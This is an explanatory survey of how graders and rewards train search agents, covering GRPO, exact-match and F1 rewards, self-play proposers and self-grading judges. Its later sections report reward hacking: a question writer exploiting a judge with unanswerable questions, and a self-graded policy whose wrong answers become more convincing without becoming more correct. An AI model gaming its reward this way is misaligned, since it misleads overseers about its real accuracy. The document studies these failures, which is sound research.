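# Self-graded and externally graded rewards in training search agents

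## What a search agent is and how a reward trains it

A search agent is a language model that answers questions by writing search queries, reading the results, and writing more queries until it has enough for an answer. Without search, a model can answer only from what its weights encode, so it tends to do poorly on recent or obscure facts. Prompting alone helps a model search well only up to a point, and much recent work uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question several times, each attempt receives a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy.

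The grader is whatever scores the agent's attempts. It might be a few lines of code that compare the answer with a stored one, or it might be a language model, possibly the same one being trained. The choice matters because training uses only the reward to distinguish good attempts from bad ones, so the policy learns from the grader's wrong scores just as it does from the correct ones.

### One rollout

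Most experiments use some version of the set-up that Jin, Zeng and colleagues built in *Search-R1* (2025). One of their example questions asks for the location of the company that distributed "Revenge", a single by the American rapper XXXTentacion. The model has to identify the company and then find its location. A single search based on the question alone will probably not be enough, because the second query has to name something that the model learns only by reading the first passage (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, 2026).

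The model begins its attempt by writing a line or two of reasoning, then a query about the single's distributor inside search tags. When the software running the model detects the closing tag, it halts generation and sends the query to a search engine (in these experiments, usually an index of 2018 Wikipedia). It pastes the top passages into the text after the query, and the model continues writing with those passages in its context. The top passage is about a mixtape, also called "Revenge", which Empire Distribution released in May 2017. The model takes Empire to be the company and writes a second query asking for its location. The search returns a passage about Empire, which has headquarters in San Francisco and offices in New York and Atlanta. The model writes "San Francisco, California" between answer tags, which ends the attempt. A complete attempt like this, from first query to final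 answer, is called a rollout.

A rollout can also end when it reaches a limit on turns or tokens (words or pieces of words). *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) allows four search turns by default, while Jayadas and colleagues allow ten turns and 8,192 tokens. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the Search-R1 software inserts an instruction to rethink and continues the rollout.

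The stored answer to the question is also "San Francisco, California", so this rollout earns a reward of 1. But the question was about the single, and the passage was about the mixtape. The inference from one to the other may well be right, but the passage that Jin and colleagues print doesn't establish it. The reward is the same whether or not the inference is right.

### Which tokens the training touches

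A finished rollout contains both text that the model wrote and text that the search engine returned. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of tokens, which makes little sense for tokens the model didn't generate. Jin and colleagues therefore use masking. They mark each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if it came from a retrieved passage, and compute the training objective only over the tokens marked 1. Jayadas and colleagues point out that without masking, training would teach the model to predict encyclopedia text that it did not generate.

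So in the "Revenge" rollout, the reasoning, both queries and the answer count. The passages don't, but they still affect the result because everything the model writes after them depends on them.

Masking depends on who produced a token, not on what it contains. *R-Search* (2025), a related training method, has the model write out the evidence it takes from the passages, and those tokens are included in training. By the same logic, a sentence the model copies word for word from a passage into its answer is also the model's own output, so the reward acts on it.

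### From a score to an update

The reward is one number for a whole rollout, and training has to turn it into a push on each token. The usual method is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do. GRPO drops that network. It samples a group of rollouts on the same question and compares each one with its siblings. If rollout *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

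*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token the model wrote in rollout *i* gets this same advantage. A positive value makes those tokens more likely in future, and a negative value makes them less likely. Training therefore reinforces a poor query in a successful rollout as much as the good query that made the rollout succeed.

If four rollouts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, their mean score is 0.5. Each score is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update makes the policy more likely to produce the two successful rollouts and less likely to produce the two failed ones.

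Now suppose that the second rollout answered "New York", where Empire has only an office, and the grader accepted it. The scores become 1, 1, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The three accepted rollouts get about +0.58 each, and the remaining failure gets about −1.73. The wrong rollout has gone from −1 to +0.58, so training now reinforces its queries, reasoning and answer as strongly as those of the two correct rollouts, which have dropped from +1 to +0.58.

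Grading errors can do more harm on hard questions. If all four rollouts fail and the grader marks them all correctly, the scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, and the model learns nothing from the group because the scores have no spread. If the grader wrongly accepts one rollout, the scores become 0, 1, 0, 0, and that failed rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, the largest possible in a group of four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, explains that dividing by the standard deviation generally gives larger advantages on questions where nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

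Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, omits the division by the group's standard deviation, so the accepted failure would get +0.75 instead of +1.73. DAPO, another variant, discards groups whose scores are all equal, but it keeps this group because the wrong acceptance made the scores unequal. The accepted failure's advantage stays positive under both. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how the three methods relate and show that, for right-or-wrong rewards, the whole GRPO update on a question equals the group's standard deviation times a difference: the average direction that would make the accepted rollouts more likely, minus the average direction for the rejected ones. So the policy moves toward whatever the accepted rollouts have in common, which could be a confident tone.

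GRPO normally limits how fast the policy changes in two ways. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting away from a fixed reference model, usually the model it started as. Some experiments leave the penalty out. Neither mechanism corrects a reward that favors the wrong behavior. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges in its closing discussion that such methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and that nobody can guarantee the signal is reliable.

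### Four questions about a grader

A self-graded reward comes from the policy or from a grader that shares its weights, and an externally graded reward comes from anything else. This common distinction combines four questions that have separate answers.

A grader with the policy's weights probably shares many of its misconceptions, because any false fact stored in those weights is still there when grading starts.

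A grader with frozen weights keeps the same errors throughout training, so a trick that exploits one of them keeps working. Its scores also stay comparable over the run. If the grader changes, a rising reward could mean better answers or more lenient grading.

Grading is usually much easier with a reference answer, because the grader only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, not whether the answer is true. But reference answers cost money and can be too narrow. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the Search-R1 agent answered "Weezer", which is arguably right because the album is self-titled. The stored answer was "The Blue Album", and Jin and colleagues list the case as a failure.

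Only a grader that sees the retrieved passages could detect that the agent in the "Revenge" rollout had read about a mixtape.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, use three graders for the same kind of search agent: a string match against the stored answer, a fixed copy of the starting model, and a judge that shares the policy's weights as they change. Their judge prompt contains the question and the proposed answer but no reference answer, and the judge can run searches before giving a verdict. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, uses judges from other model families, with frozen Llama and OLMo models grading a Qwen policy on school mathematics. Those judges are given only the problem and the policy's solution.

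| Grader | Whose weights? | Frozen? | Sees a reference? | Sees evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String match | None, it is a rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy of the starting model | The policy's, as of step zero | Yes | No | Only what it looks up |
| Judge sharing the policy's weights | The policy's, as of now | No | No | Only what it looks up |
| Judge from another family | Another model's | Yes | No | No |

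The copy of the starting model is hard to classify as a self-grader or an external one. It is identical to the policy at step zero, but training updates only the policy. After the first update, the copy is therefore a frozen external evaluator, although it begins with all of the policy's blind spots. Most of the other entries also depend on the developer's choices. For example, a developer could give the judge from another model family a reference answer or the retrieved passages, which would make it a quite different grader with the same weights.

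### Measuring how often a grader is wrong

A grader can reject a right answer or accept a wrong one. Its true-positive rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Wang gives an example of a false positive. The problem asks for the total number of pictures drawn when Randy drew 5, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly gets 5, 8 and 28, but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accepted the solution, which a string match against "41" would have rejected.

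Many judges produce a score instead of a verdict, so their true-positive and false-positive rates depend on the threshold for accepting an answer. For example, a judge might give two right answers 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, it accepts both right answers and one of the wrong ones, for a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers these rates to 0.5 and 0. To compare judges fairly, Wang sets each judge's threshold so that 80% of right answers pass, then measures the share of wrong answers that also pass.

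AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, avoids choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the grader scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. In the example there are four such pairs, and the right answer scores higher in three, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC normally pools answers to many questions, so a judge that scores answers to easy questions high and answers to hard ones low could get a respectable AUC and still be useless for GRPO, which only compares answers to the same question.

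False positives look more serious once GRPO trains on them. Suppose the false-positive rate is 20% and all four rollouts on a hard question are wrong. If the grader's errors are independent, it has a 1 − 0.8⁴ − 0.2⁴, or about 59%, chance of accepting some of the four but not all. Each time that happens, GRPO reinforces wrong answers, when correct grading would have given the group no training signal. With eight rollouts, the chance is about 83%. Real errors on one question are surely correlated, since the rollouts often share the same wrong answer, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

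Both rates, and AUC, also depend on which answers the grader scores. Researchers usually measure them on answers from the policy before training. Training changes those answers, so the false-positive rate can rise even if the grader doesn't change.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it similarly, as a policy improving its measured score by exploiting gaps or quirks in the measure.

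Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call the reward used in training the proxy, and they compare it with the true reward, the one the designer cares about. The two are hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the true rewards are 1 and 2. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, even though it ignores the kitchen. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe to optimize, depending on what it leaves out.

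Definitions of reward hacking differ on whether true performance has to fall. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) requires the optimized policy to earn less true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. Suppose that a judge's acceptance rate climbs from 50% to 90% during a run while true accuracy stays at 40%. If the base is the starting policy, this is not reward hacking, because true accuracy did not fall. A broader definition that doesn't require a fall would include this run, and it seems more useful for training search agents, since the run wastes its whole budget while looking like a success.

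The "Revenge" rollout is a single answer that may have been lucky, so it is not reward hacking. The behavior would become reward hacking if training led the agent to skip checking more often because unchecked answers earn as much reward as careful ones. The reward curve would not show this change. Detecting it requires a hidden check, which is a measure of correctness not used in training, such as a set of questions whose reference answers the grader never gets.

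## Grading the final answer against a reference answer

The simplest externally graded reward compares the agent's final answer with a stored reference answer. A few lines of code can do this, so grading takes almost no compute, and the score doesn't depend on how confident the agent's reasoning sounds. The developer still has to decide what counts as a match, and someone has to write the reference answers.

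### What counts as a match

Exact match gives 1 if the agent's answer is the same as the reference answer after both are normalised, and 0 otherwise. Normalising typically means putting the text in lower case and dropping punctuation and articles, so "blue album" would match "The Blue Album".

Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision, *P*, is the share of the agent's words that are in the reference answer, and recall, *R*, is the share of the reference answer's words that the agent wrote. The score is their harmonic mean:

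F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose the reference answer is "San Francisco, California" and the agent writes "San Francisco". Exact match gives 0. F1 gives 0.8, since precision is 1 and recall is 2/3, and this seems fairer. But F1 also gives 0.67 to "San Diego, California", which names the wrong city but shares two of its three words with the reference answer.

These differences lead to quite different updates in GRPO. If four rollouts answer "San Francisco", "San Diego, California", "New York" and "Atlanta", exact match scores them all 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Under F1, their advantages are about +1.17, +0.81, −0.99 and −0.99, so the update reinforces the right city but also reinforces San Diego almost as strongly.

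A third option is to ask a language model whether the two answers mean the same thing. The model should accept "San Francisco" and reject "San Diego", but this check requires a model call, and the model can also make mistakes. *CoEvoKG* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses string matching for the easy cases and a language model for the rest.

### The Search-R1 recipe

Most of this work follows Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2025. Search-R1 adds a search engine to the approach of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason from a score on its final answers. The Search-R1 reward is based on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer. With the same retriever, training data and starting models, the two models trained this way scored an average of 41% and 20% higher, in relative terms, than baselines that use retrieval without this training.

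*ReSearch* (2025), which came out in the same month, also trains a model to search without showing it any worked examples. Its reward is token F1, except that an answer sharing no words with the reference still earns 0.1 if the rollout has the right format. So the method had two versions from the start, and neither project varied the reward while holding everything else fixed.

### Exact match against F1

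Jayadas and colleagues ran that comparison in September 2026 on a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They trained it on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that each require linking two to four facts, with five rollouts per question. They tried three rewards with three random seeds each and tested the trained models on 51,713 questions from seven datasets, six of which were not used in training. The table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, for the best checkpoint in the first 180 training steps. The untrained model scored 0.092.

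| Reward | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 with the 0.1 floor | 0.322 | 0.292 | 0.308 | 0.307 |
| F1 alone | 0.313 | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| Exact match | 0.301 | 0.264 | 0.249 | 0.271 |

Training on exact match gave the worst exact-match scores with all three seeds. If the reward made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would come last every time with probability 1/27, or about 4%. The chance that any one of the three rewards would do so is 11%, so the evidence isn't overwhelming. The researchers also picked each checkpoint by its score on the test questions, which inflates all the scores, and they consider only the gap at seed 44 clearly larger than that effect. The exact-match run with that seed later recovered to 0.318 when training continued to step 310, so training on exact match may just be slower.

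Jayadas and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a small model rarely gets an exact match, so most groups score all zeros and produce no update. They didn't record how often this happened. Larger groups would make all-zero scores less common, so using more rollouts per question might help as much as changing the reward.

The weaker agents may have scored lower because they finished fewer rollouts, rather than because they gave worse answers. On questions that need several facts, the agent trained on exact match failed to finish 22.8% of its rollouts, compared with 12.7% for F1 alone and 5.0% for F1 with the floor. Among rollouts that finished after two searches, the exact-match agent was the most accurate of the three by a small margin. Exact match gives 0 both to a finished wrong answer and to a rollout that runs out of tokens, so it does less to encourage finishing.

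Results on larger models are mixed. Jayadas and colleagues cite R1-Searcher, which found that F1 worked better than exact match at 7 billion parameters, and another study that found it worked worse at 3 billion and above. In the second study, the policy trained on F1 stopped giving final answers, and F1 beat exact match only after the researchers added a penalty. Nobody seems to know what causes this collapse. It didn't happen at 0.8 billion parameters, even without the floor.

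Developers can't choose between these rewards by comparing training curves. At seed 44, F1 with the floor had the highest peak reward of the three (0.358) but the lowest peak rate of exact matches during training (20.5%), because the floor rewards wrong answers that are well formatted.

### Exact match against credit for each step

One objection to all these rewards is that they give a whole rollout the same score, including its bad queries. Zhao and colleagues tested this objection in May 2026 by comparing plain exact match with three methods that give separate credit to individual steps. GiGPO finds similar situations in different rollouts and compares what the agent did next. Tree-GRPO branches a rollout partway through and compares the branches. IGPO rewards each search by how much it raises the model's probability of producing the reference answer.

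All four methods used the same code and the same 9,000 training questions, drawn from MuSiQue and two similar datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. The test set had 4,125 questions from five datasets. Plain exact match had the highest average score in three of the five combinations of starting model and query format. On Qwen3-8B with the query format it already knew, exact match scored 49.5%, IGPO 49.1%, GiGPO 47.2% and Tree-GRPO 44.6%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, exact match scored 45.5% and IGPO 29.7%, perhaps because a weaker model's probabilities are too noisy to show which searches helped.

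Each of these scores averages four sampled answers per test question, which reduces the noise from sampling but not from the training run. In the experiments on the 0.8-billion-parameter model, changing only the seed moved the score by 3 to 5 points. A lead of 0.4 points is therefore little evidence of a real difference, but a gap of 16 points is probably real.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Zhao and colleagues compared ways of assigning credit but didn't compare exact match with F1, so exact match could be better than most step-level methods and still be worse than partial credit for the answer.

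### Right answers without good research

The same study found a more basic problem. The usual search index, built from 2018 Wikipedia, lacked supporting documents for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions. The exact-match agent still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. GRPO makes no update when the rollouts on a question are all right or all wrong, so the 831 questions that the agent always got right had no effect on training. The other 866 had a mix of right and wrong answers, and GRPO reinforced the right ones, although they probably came from the model's memory or from guessing.

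Adding the missing documents raised scores by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods. The same reward and reference answers can therefore train a noticeably better or worse agent, depending on what is in the index. The gain doesn't measure how much harm the remembered answers did, because the new documents also made thousands of questions usable for learning to search.

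Because the reward depends only on the final answer, training can also improve answers while making queries worse at finding supporting documents. Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 held-out questions and compared the trained agent's query at each step with the one the untrained model would write from the same point. After exact-match training, the agent's queries found 37.2% of the supporting documents, against 41.7% for the untrained model's, though they repeated earlier results less often.

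A lucky guess earns full reward. If a question asks which of two films came out first, an agent that ignores its search results and guesses will be right about half the time. Declining to answer scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers the reward. A correct answer taken from an unreliable page also earns as much as a well-supported one.

### Who wrote the reference answer

The experiments so far take their reference answers from public question-answering datasets. The main advantage of these answers is that the policy had no part in making any errors they contain. But the answers are expensive to write, especially for questions that need many searches, and a fixed set limits what the agent can practise on.

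In another approach, a model writes questions and answers from a collection of documents. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, did this for DR Tulu 2, released on December 1, 2026. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, describes a process that starts with a document collection and as few as 100 seeds, such as names or user queries. An agent explores the collection from each seed, then writes a question and a verifier, which is whatever the training will use to grade answers. This agent has already found the relevant documents, while the agent in training has to find them from the question alone. Writing a correct answer is therefore easier than finding one later, which is the main reason to trust a reference answer from a model that may be no smarter than the one being trained.

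The finished agent has 4 billion parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning alone, without imitating a stronger model. It averaged 49.3% on ten benchmarks covering general web research, finance and science, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier open agent, and came within 0.9 points of a model almost 100 times its size. It scored 44.6% on BrowseComp, 57.8% on FinSearchComp and 39.0% on FrontierScience-Research. Le Fil IA's *DR Tulu 2* (2026), a news summary, gives the untrained model's average as 30.8% and reports that another open agent did better on only one benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, where it scored 53.6% to the finished agent's 53.1%.

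These results show that synthetic questions and verifiers can train a strong agent, but not how accurate the verifiers were. Much else also differed from earlier work. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, the agent could make up to 150 tool calls per attempt, while some earlier open agents were limited to as few as 10. The search index also mattered, as it did for Zhao and colleagues. Using the same questions, Chen and colleagues got better results from an index expanded with relevant web pages than from a fixed one such as Wikipedia.

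Many research tasks have no short reference answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, which introduced the first DR Tulu, argues that training on short, easily checked answers doesn't extend to realistic long reports, and grades those reports against lists of criteria instead.

### When the agent writes its own questions

Self-play methods also train a question writer, called the proposer, alongside the search agent, called the solver. The solver learns to answer the proposer's questions by searching. Both usually start as copies of the same model. The solver's reward can still be exact match against a stored answer, which is the same form of reward that Search-R1 uses.

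The difference shows up when the stored answer is wrong. Suppose the proposer reads the passage about the "Revenge" mixtape, takes it to be about the single, and writes a question about the single's distributor with Empire as the answer. If Empire did not distribute the single, a solver that makes the same mistake scores 1, and one that finds the true distributor scores 0. The solver started with the same weights as the proposer, so it is more likely than an unrelated model to make the same mistake. The string comparison is external, but the stored answer came from a model with the same starting weights as the solver, so the reward is partly self-graded.

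Many of these methods also reward the proposer for questions that are difficult for the solver, which could make the problem worse. If two of eight rollouts match the stored answer, the question may be hard, or it may be easy but have a wrong stored answer that two rollouts happened to give.

Search Self-play, an early method of this kind, takes answers from public datasets instead of having the proposer invent them. For each answer, the proposer searches for material and writes a new question. A filter then checks whether the evidence the proposer collected is enough to answer the question. This should remove most unanswerable questions, but the remaining questions can have more than one right answer. If the stored answer is "San Francisco" and the new question asks where Empire has an office, "New York" is correct but scores 0. Li and colleagues, who propose a competing method, write that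 Search Self-play tends to degenerate.

Dr. Zero dropped the public datasets and had the proposer generate both questions and answers from passages in the search index. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) audited reproductions of Dr. Zero with two different starting models. The proposer had written more than 80% of the supposedly multi-step questions without searching, and for most questions the answer was already in the starting passage. The answers may well have been correct, but the questions didn't teach the multi-step search they were labeled as requiring. A difficulty reward couldn't detect this because it depends only on how often the solver succeeds.

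Dr. Free takes its answers from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It samples a chain of linked entities, for example from a song to its distributor to a city, and uses the last entity as the answer. Filters remove chains that loop back on themselves, relations with many possible targets, names that could refer to several things, and entities without a matching Wikipedia passage. The proposer then only has to write a question that leads to the answer. The answer must also appear in a supporting passage other than the first.

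The proposer's main reward measures whether the question needs all the evidence. A frozen copy of a model computes the average log-probability per word piece of the stored answer, first with all the passages in the chain, then with various shortcuts: no passages, the first passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage on its own. If *g* is the score with full evidence minus the best shortcut score, the reward is

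3 × tanh(max(0, *g*) / 3)

Suppose the answer scores −0.4 with all the passages, −2.5 with none and −0.6 with only the last one. Then *g* is 0.2 rather than 2.1, and the proposer's reward is only about 0.2, because the last passage alone was nearly enough. The solver doesn't have to attempt the question, which makes training the proposer more than seven times faster. Across five starting models, Qian and colleagues report gains of 1.7 to 9.5 points over Dr. Zero on multi-step questions.

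This reward is good at detecting shortcuts, but it wouldn't reliably detect a badly worded question, because the passages could make "San Francisco" very likely even when the question has other right answers. The frozen model also isn't independent of the policy. It is the starting model in the first round and the previous round's solver in each later round, so the policy's earlier weights help determine which questions its successor trains on.

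CoEvoKG, the method of Li and colleagues, also starts from chains of entities, which it builds by following links between Wikipedia articles. The proposer can choose any entity in the chain as the answer. A simple filter removes broken questions and ones that give the answer away. A language model then compares each remaining question with its chain and scores whether it is faithful to the chain, needs several steps, has a single answer and is clear. If no question for a chain passes, a human-written question takes its place. Human-written questions filled about 40% of the slots early in training and 25% later, so a good part of the training still used human reference answers.

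Li and colleagues also try to separate supported answers from lucky ones. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 plus up to 0.2, depending on how well the evidence supports each link in the solver's path. The support score is a geometric mean, so one weak link lowers it sharply. For example, links of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.3. A wrong answer gets nothing, however good the path. CoEvoKG raised average accuracy on six datasets by 10 to 12 points over the untrained models for three starting models, and it beat competing training methods by 2.6 to 3.7 points with the same training budget.

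Those datasets have answers that the proposer didn't write, so the gains don't come from agents agreeing with themselves. The training loop is less independent, because when the solver answers correctly with a well-supported path, CoEvoKG adds the passages the solver found to the graph, and later rounds use that graph to write questions and score paths. If a wrong connection passes the checks, it can be used as evidence to grade the next agent.

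## Letting the agent grade its own answers

In self-play, the solver's answer still has to match a stored answer, which a copy of the same model may have written. A simpler approach drops the stored answer. The model attempts a question and then judges whether its attempt is right, and that judgment becomes the reward.

Self-grading needs no labels, so a developer can train on any question, including ones nobody has answered. The grader can also accept "Weezer" for "The Blue Album", which a string match can't. And because the policy is its own grader, what it learns about searching might also improve its grading.

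### The original self-rewarding model

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of a grader that improves with the policy. The usual method at the time was to train a reward model on human preferences, freeze it, and train the language model against it. Yuan and colleagues argued that the human data limits how good the reward model can be, and that freezing it prevents later improvement.

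"Self-Rewarding Language Models" first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written responses to instructions and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. For each new prompt, the model wrote four responses and scored each one out of five. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a pair for direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The updated model then wrote and scored the responses for another round.

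On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 9.9% after fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of self-graded training and 20.4% after two. The model also got better at grading. But it did not improve at mathematics and logical reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the training mainly helped it use knowledge it already had. The grading prompt may be part of the reason, because it lists relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise as criteria but does not explicitly include correctness.

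### A search agent that judges itself

Sun and colleagues brought self-grading to search agents in October 2025. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching Wikipedia and compared their three graders. String match did worst, although it was the only grader that used the reference answers. A fixed copy of the starting model did better, and the judge that shared the policy's weights did best, with accuracy that kept growing during training. Their explanation is that a model can accept right answers that a rule rejects, and that the shared-weight judge gets better at checking answers as the policy gets better at searching. They don't report how many wrong answers each judge accepted in this comparison, so it isn't clear how much each effect contributed.

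They then built a system called Agentic Self-Learning, in which one model acts as question writer, policy and judge. Each cycle trains these roles in turn.

The question writer produces a question with an answer, and the judge checks the pair several times. If the average score is high enough, the system keeps the question. The policy attempts it several times, and the judge marks each attempt right or wrong. The question writer's reward is the entropy of those marks, which measures how evenly they split. If the judge accepts a share *p* of the attempts, the entropy in bits is

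*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If the judge accepts four of eight attempts at a question, the entropy of its verdicts is 1 bit. One acceptance gives about 0.54 bits, and none or eight give 0. The aim is to reward questions that the policy can sometimes answer, because it can learn the most from them. The judge then trains on its marks from this stage. Finally, the policy trains on the new questions, with the judge's verdicts as its reward.

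This system kept improving over several cycles without any human-labeled questions and ended up outperforming Search-R1, which improved faster at first and then declined. The judge also improved on a test that mixed correct answers from public datasets with wrong answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Those wrong answers may be easier to spot than the policy's own mistakes, which come with the search history that led the same model to make them.

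### How the question writer exploited the judge

When Sun and colleagues removed the judge's training phase, the system worked normally at first. By the third cycle, the question writer had learned to write questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge couldn't assess answers to these questions, so its marks became close to random. Such marks split fairly evenly and therefore have high entropy, so the question writer received a high reward for useless questions. The policy learned little from them, and its test accuracy stopped rising.

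The question writer, not the agent answering the questions, hacked the reward, so the experiment is limited evidence about judges in general. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to a frozen judge, but a search agent that trains on a fixed set of questions has no question writer and no entropy reward, so it couldn't fail in this way. It's also unclear how frozen the judge was. The three roles share weights, so the judge could still change when the other roles train, even if its own training phase is skipped.

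Restoring that phase made the hacking much less severe. The judge is trained with a rule that only compares its new verdict with the score stored alongside the attempt, which the judge itself produced earlier in the cycle. Sun and colleagues describe this training as grounded in rule-based verification, but the rule doesn't check the verdict against any outside source.

Suppose the judge accepts a particular answer 70% of the time. Most of its stored scores for that answer will be acceptances, so it does best by accepting every time. Training therefore pushes the acceptance rate toward 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. This would make the judge's marks more consistent, which would reduce the entropy that the question writer is rewarded for. Training can remove random errors, but it can't directly correct a mistake that the judge usually makes.

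Progress still leveled off after several cycles. In the third cycle, Sun and colleagues added real data to the judge's training, pairing true answers from 1% of Search-R1's training set with wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini. The policy's test accuracy rose above what it had reached with self-generated data alone, so the best version of the system did use labels, though very few. Other systems also update a grader that shares the agent's weights, such as the critic in *CAFE* (2026).

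### Self-grading with outside help

Self-grading is easier if the model has something to check its answer against. In *LLM Agents for Search via Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Level Self-Evaluation*, da Costa and Souza Filho of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro let the policy grade itself but showed it the reference answer, so it only had to decide whether the two answers meant the same thing. Before training, its verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1-mini's 90% of the time. The researchers didn't repeat this check after training, when the policy's answers and judgments had both changed.

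Da Costa and Souza Filho also had the policy score its whole search. A search with no errors scored 1.0, one that stopped too early scored 0.2, and one that ended in an answer from the model's memory scored 0, even if the answer was right. The untrained model gave very inconsistent scores, so they first fine-tuned it on 5,000 evaluations by GPT-4.1. Adding this score to the reward raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points over a reward for the final answer alone.

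It's hard to know how much of that gain came from self-grading. Only the agent with the extra score started from the fine-tuned weights, so it may have learned something about good searches from GPT-4.1 before reinforcement learning began. It also almost never ran out of tokens or steps, while running out caused 18% of the other agent's errors. The main results come from single runs, although preliminary reruns gave similar numbers.

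*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares self-judging with larger judges more directly, but on open-ended medical and scientific questions rather than search. Each question comes with a list of criteria, and the judge decides whether the response meets each one. The method then divides the reward among the response's tokens. It computes the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model), multiplies this gradient by the embedding, and converts the results into shares that add up to 1.

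The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 32.2 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, before training, 44.5 after training with a judge of the same size, and 45.9 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. On three other benchmarks, its scores with the self-judge were within 1.8 points of those with the best larger judge. The self-judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, and the criteria made grading much easier. A small model can probably check whether a response recommends seeing a doctor, even if it couldn't work out on its own that the response should.

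### More convincing answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested self-grading without reference answers or question-specific criteria. Qwen3 models answered school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. For each training question, each model wrote four answers and judged them itself. DPO then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou kept the true answers hidden from the models and used them as a check.

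The main experiment trained a 4-billion-parameter model for two rounds, with three random seeds. On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while the share that were correct fell slightly, from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Acceptance can rise in this way because it combines two kinds of answers. A share of the answers equal to the accuracy is right, and the judge accepts those at its true-positive rate. The rest are wrong, and the judge accepts those at its false-positive rate. So

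acceptance = accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Before training, the judge's true-positive rate was 0.964 and its false-positive rate was 0.651. With 20.9% of answers correct, these rates predict an acceptance rate of 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, which matches the measured value. About 72% of the accepted answers were therefore wrong. The true-positive rate had almost no room to rise and accuracy barely moved, so nearly all the later increase in the acceptance rate came from the false-positive rate, which reached 0.906 in one run.

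To test whether the false-positive rate was rising because the judge had become more lenient, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it the trained policy's wrong answers on a sample of 128 questions. It accepted 89% of them, compared with 65% of the wrong answers from before training, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted from the trained policy were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, but contained arithmetic mistakes.

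Zhou also ran the same training with the true answers as the reward. Accuracy rose by about 0.03, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflation.

### When the gap can grow

Subtracting accuracy from both sides of the formula gives the amount by which the judge overstates the policy's accuracy:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × (1 − true-positive rate)

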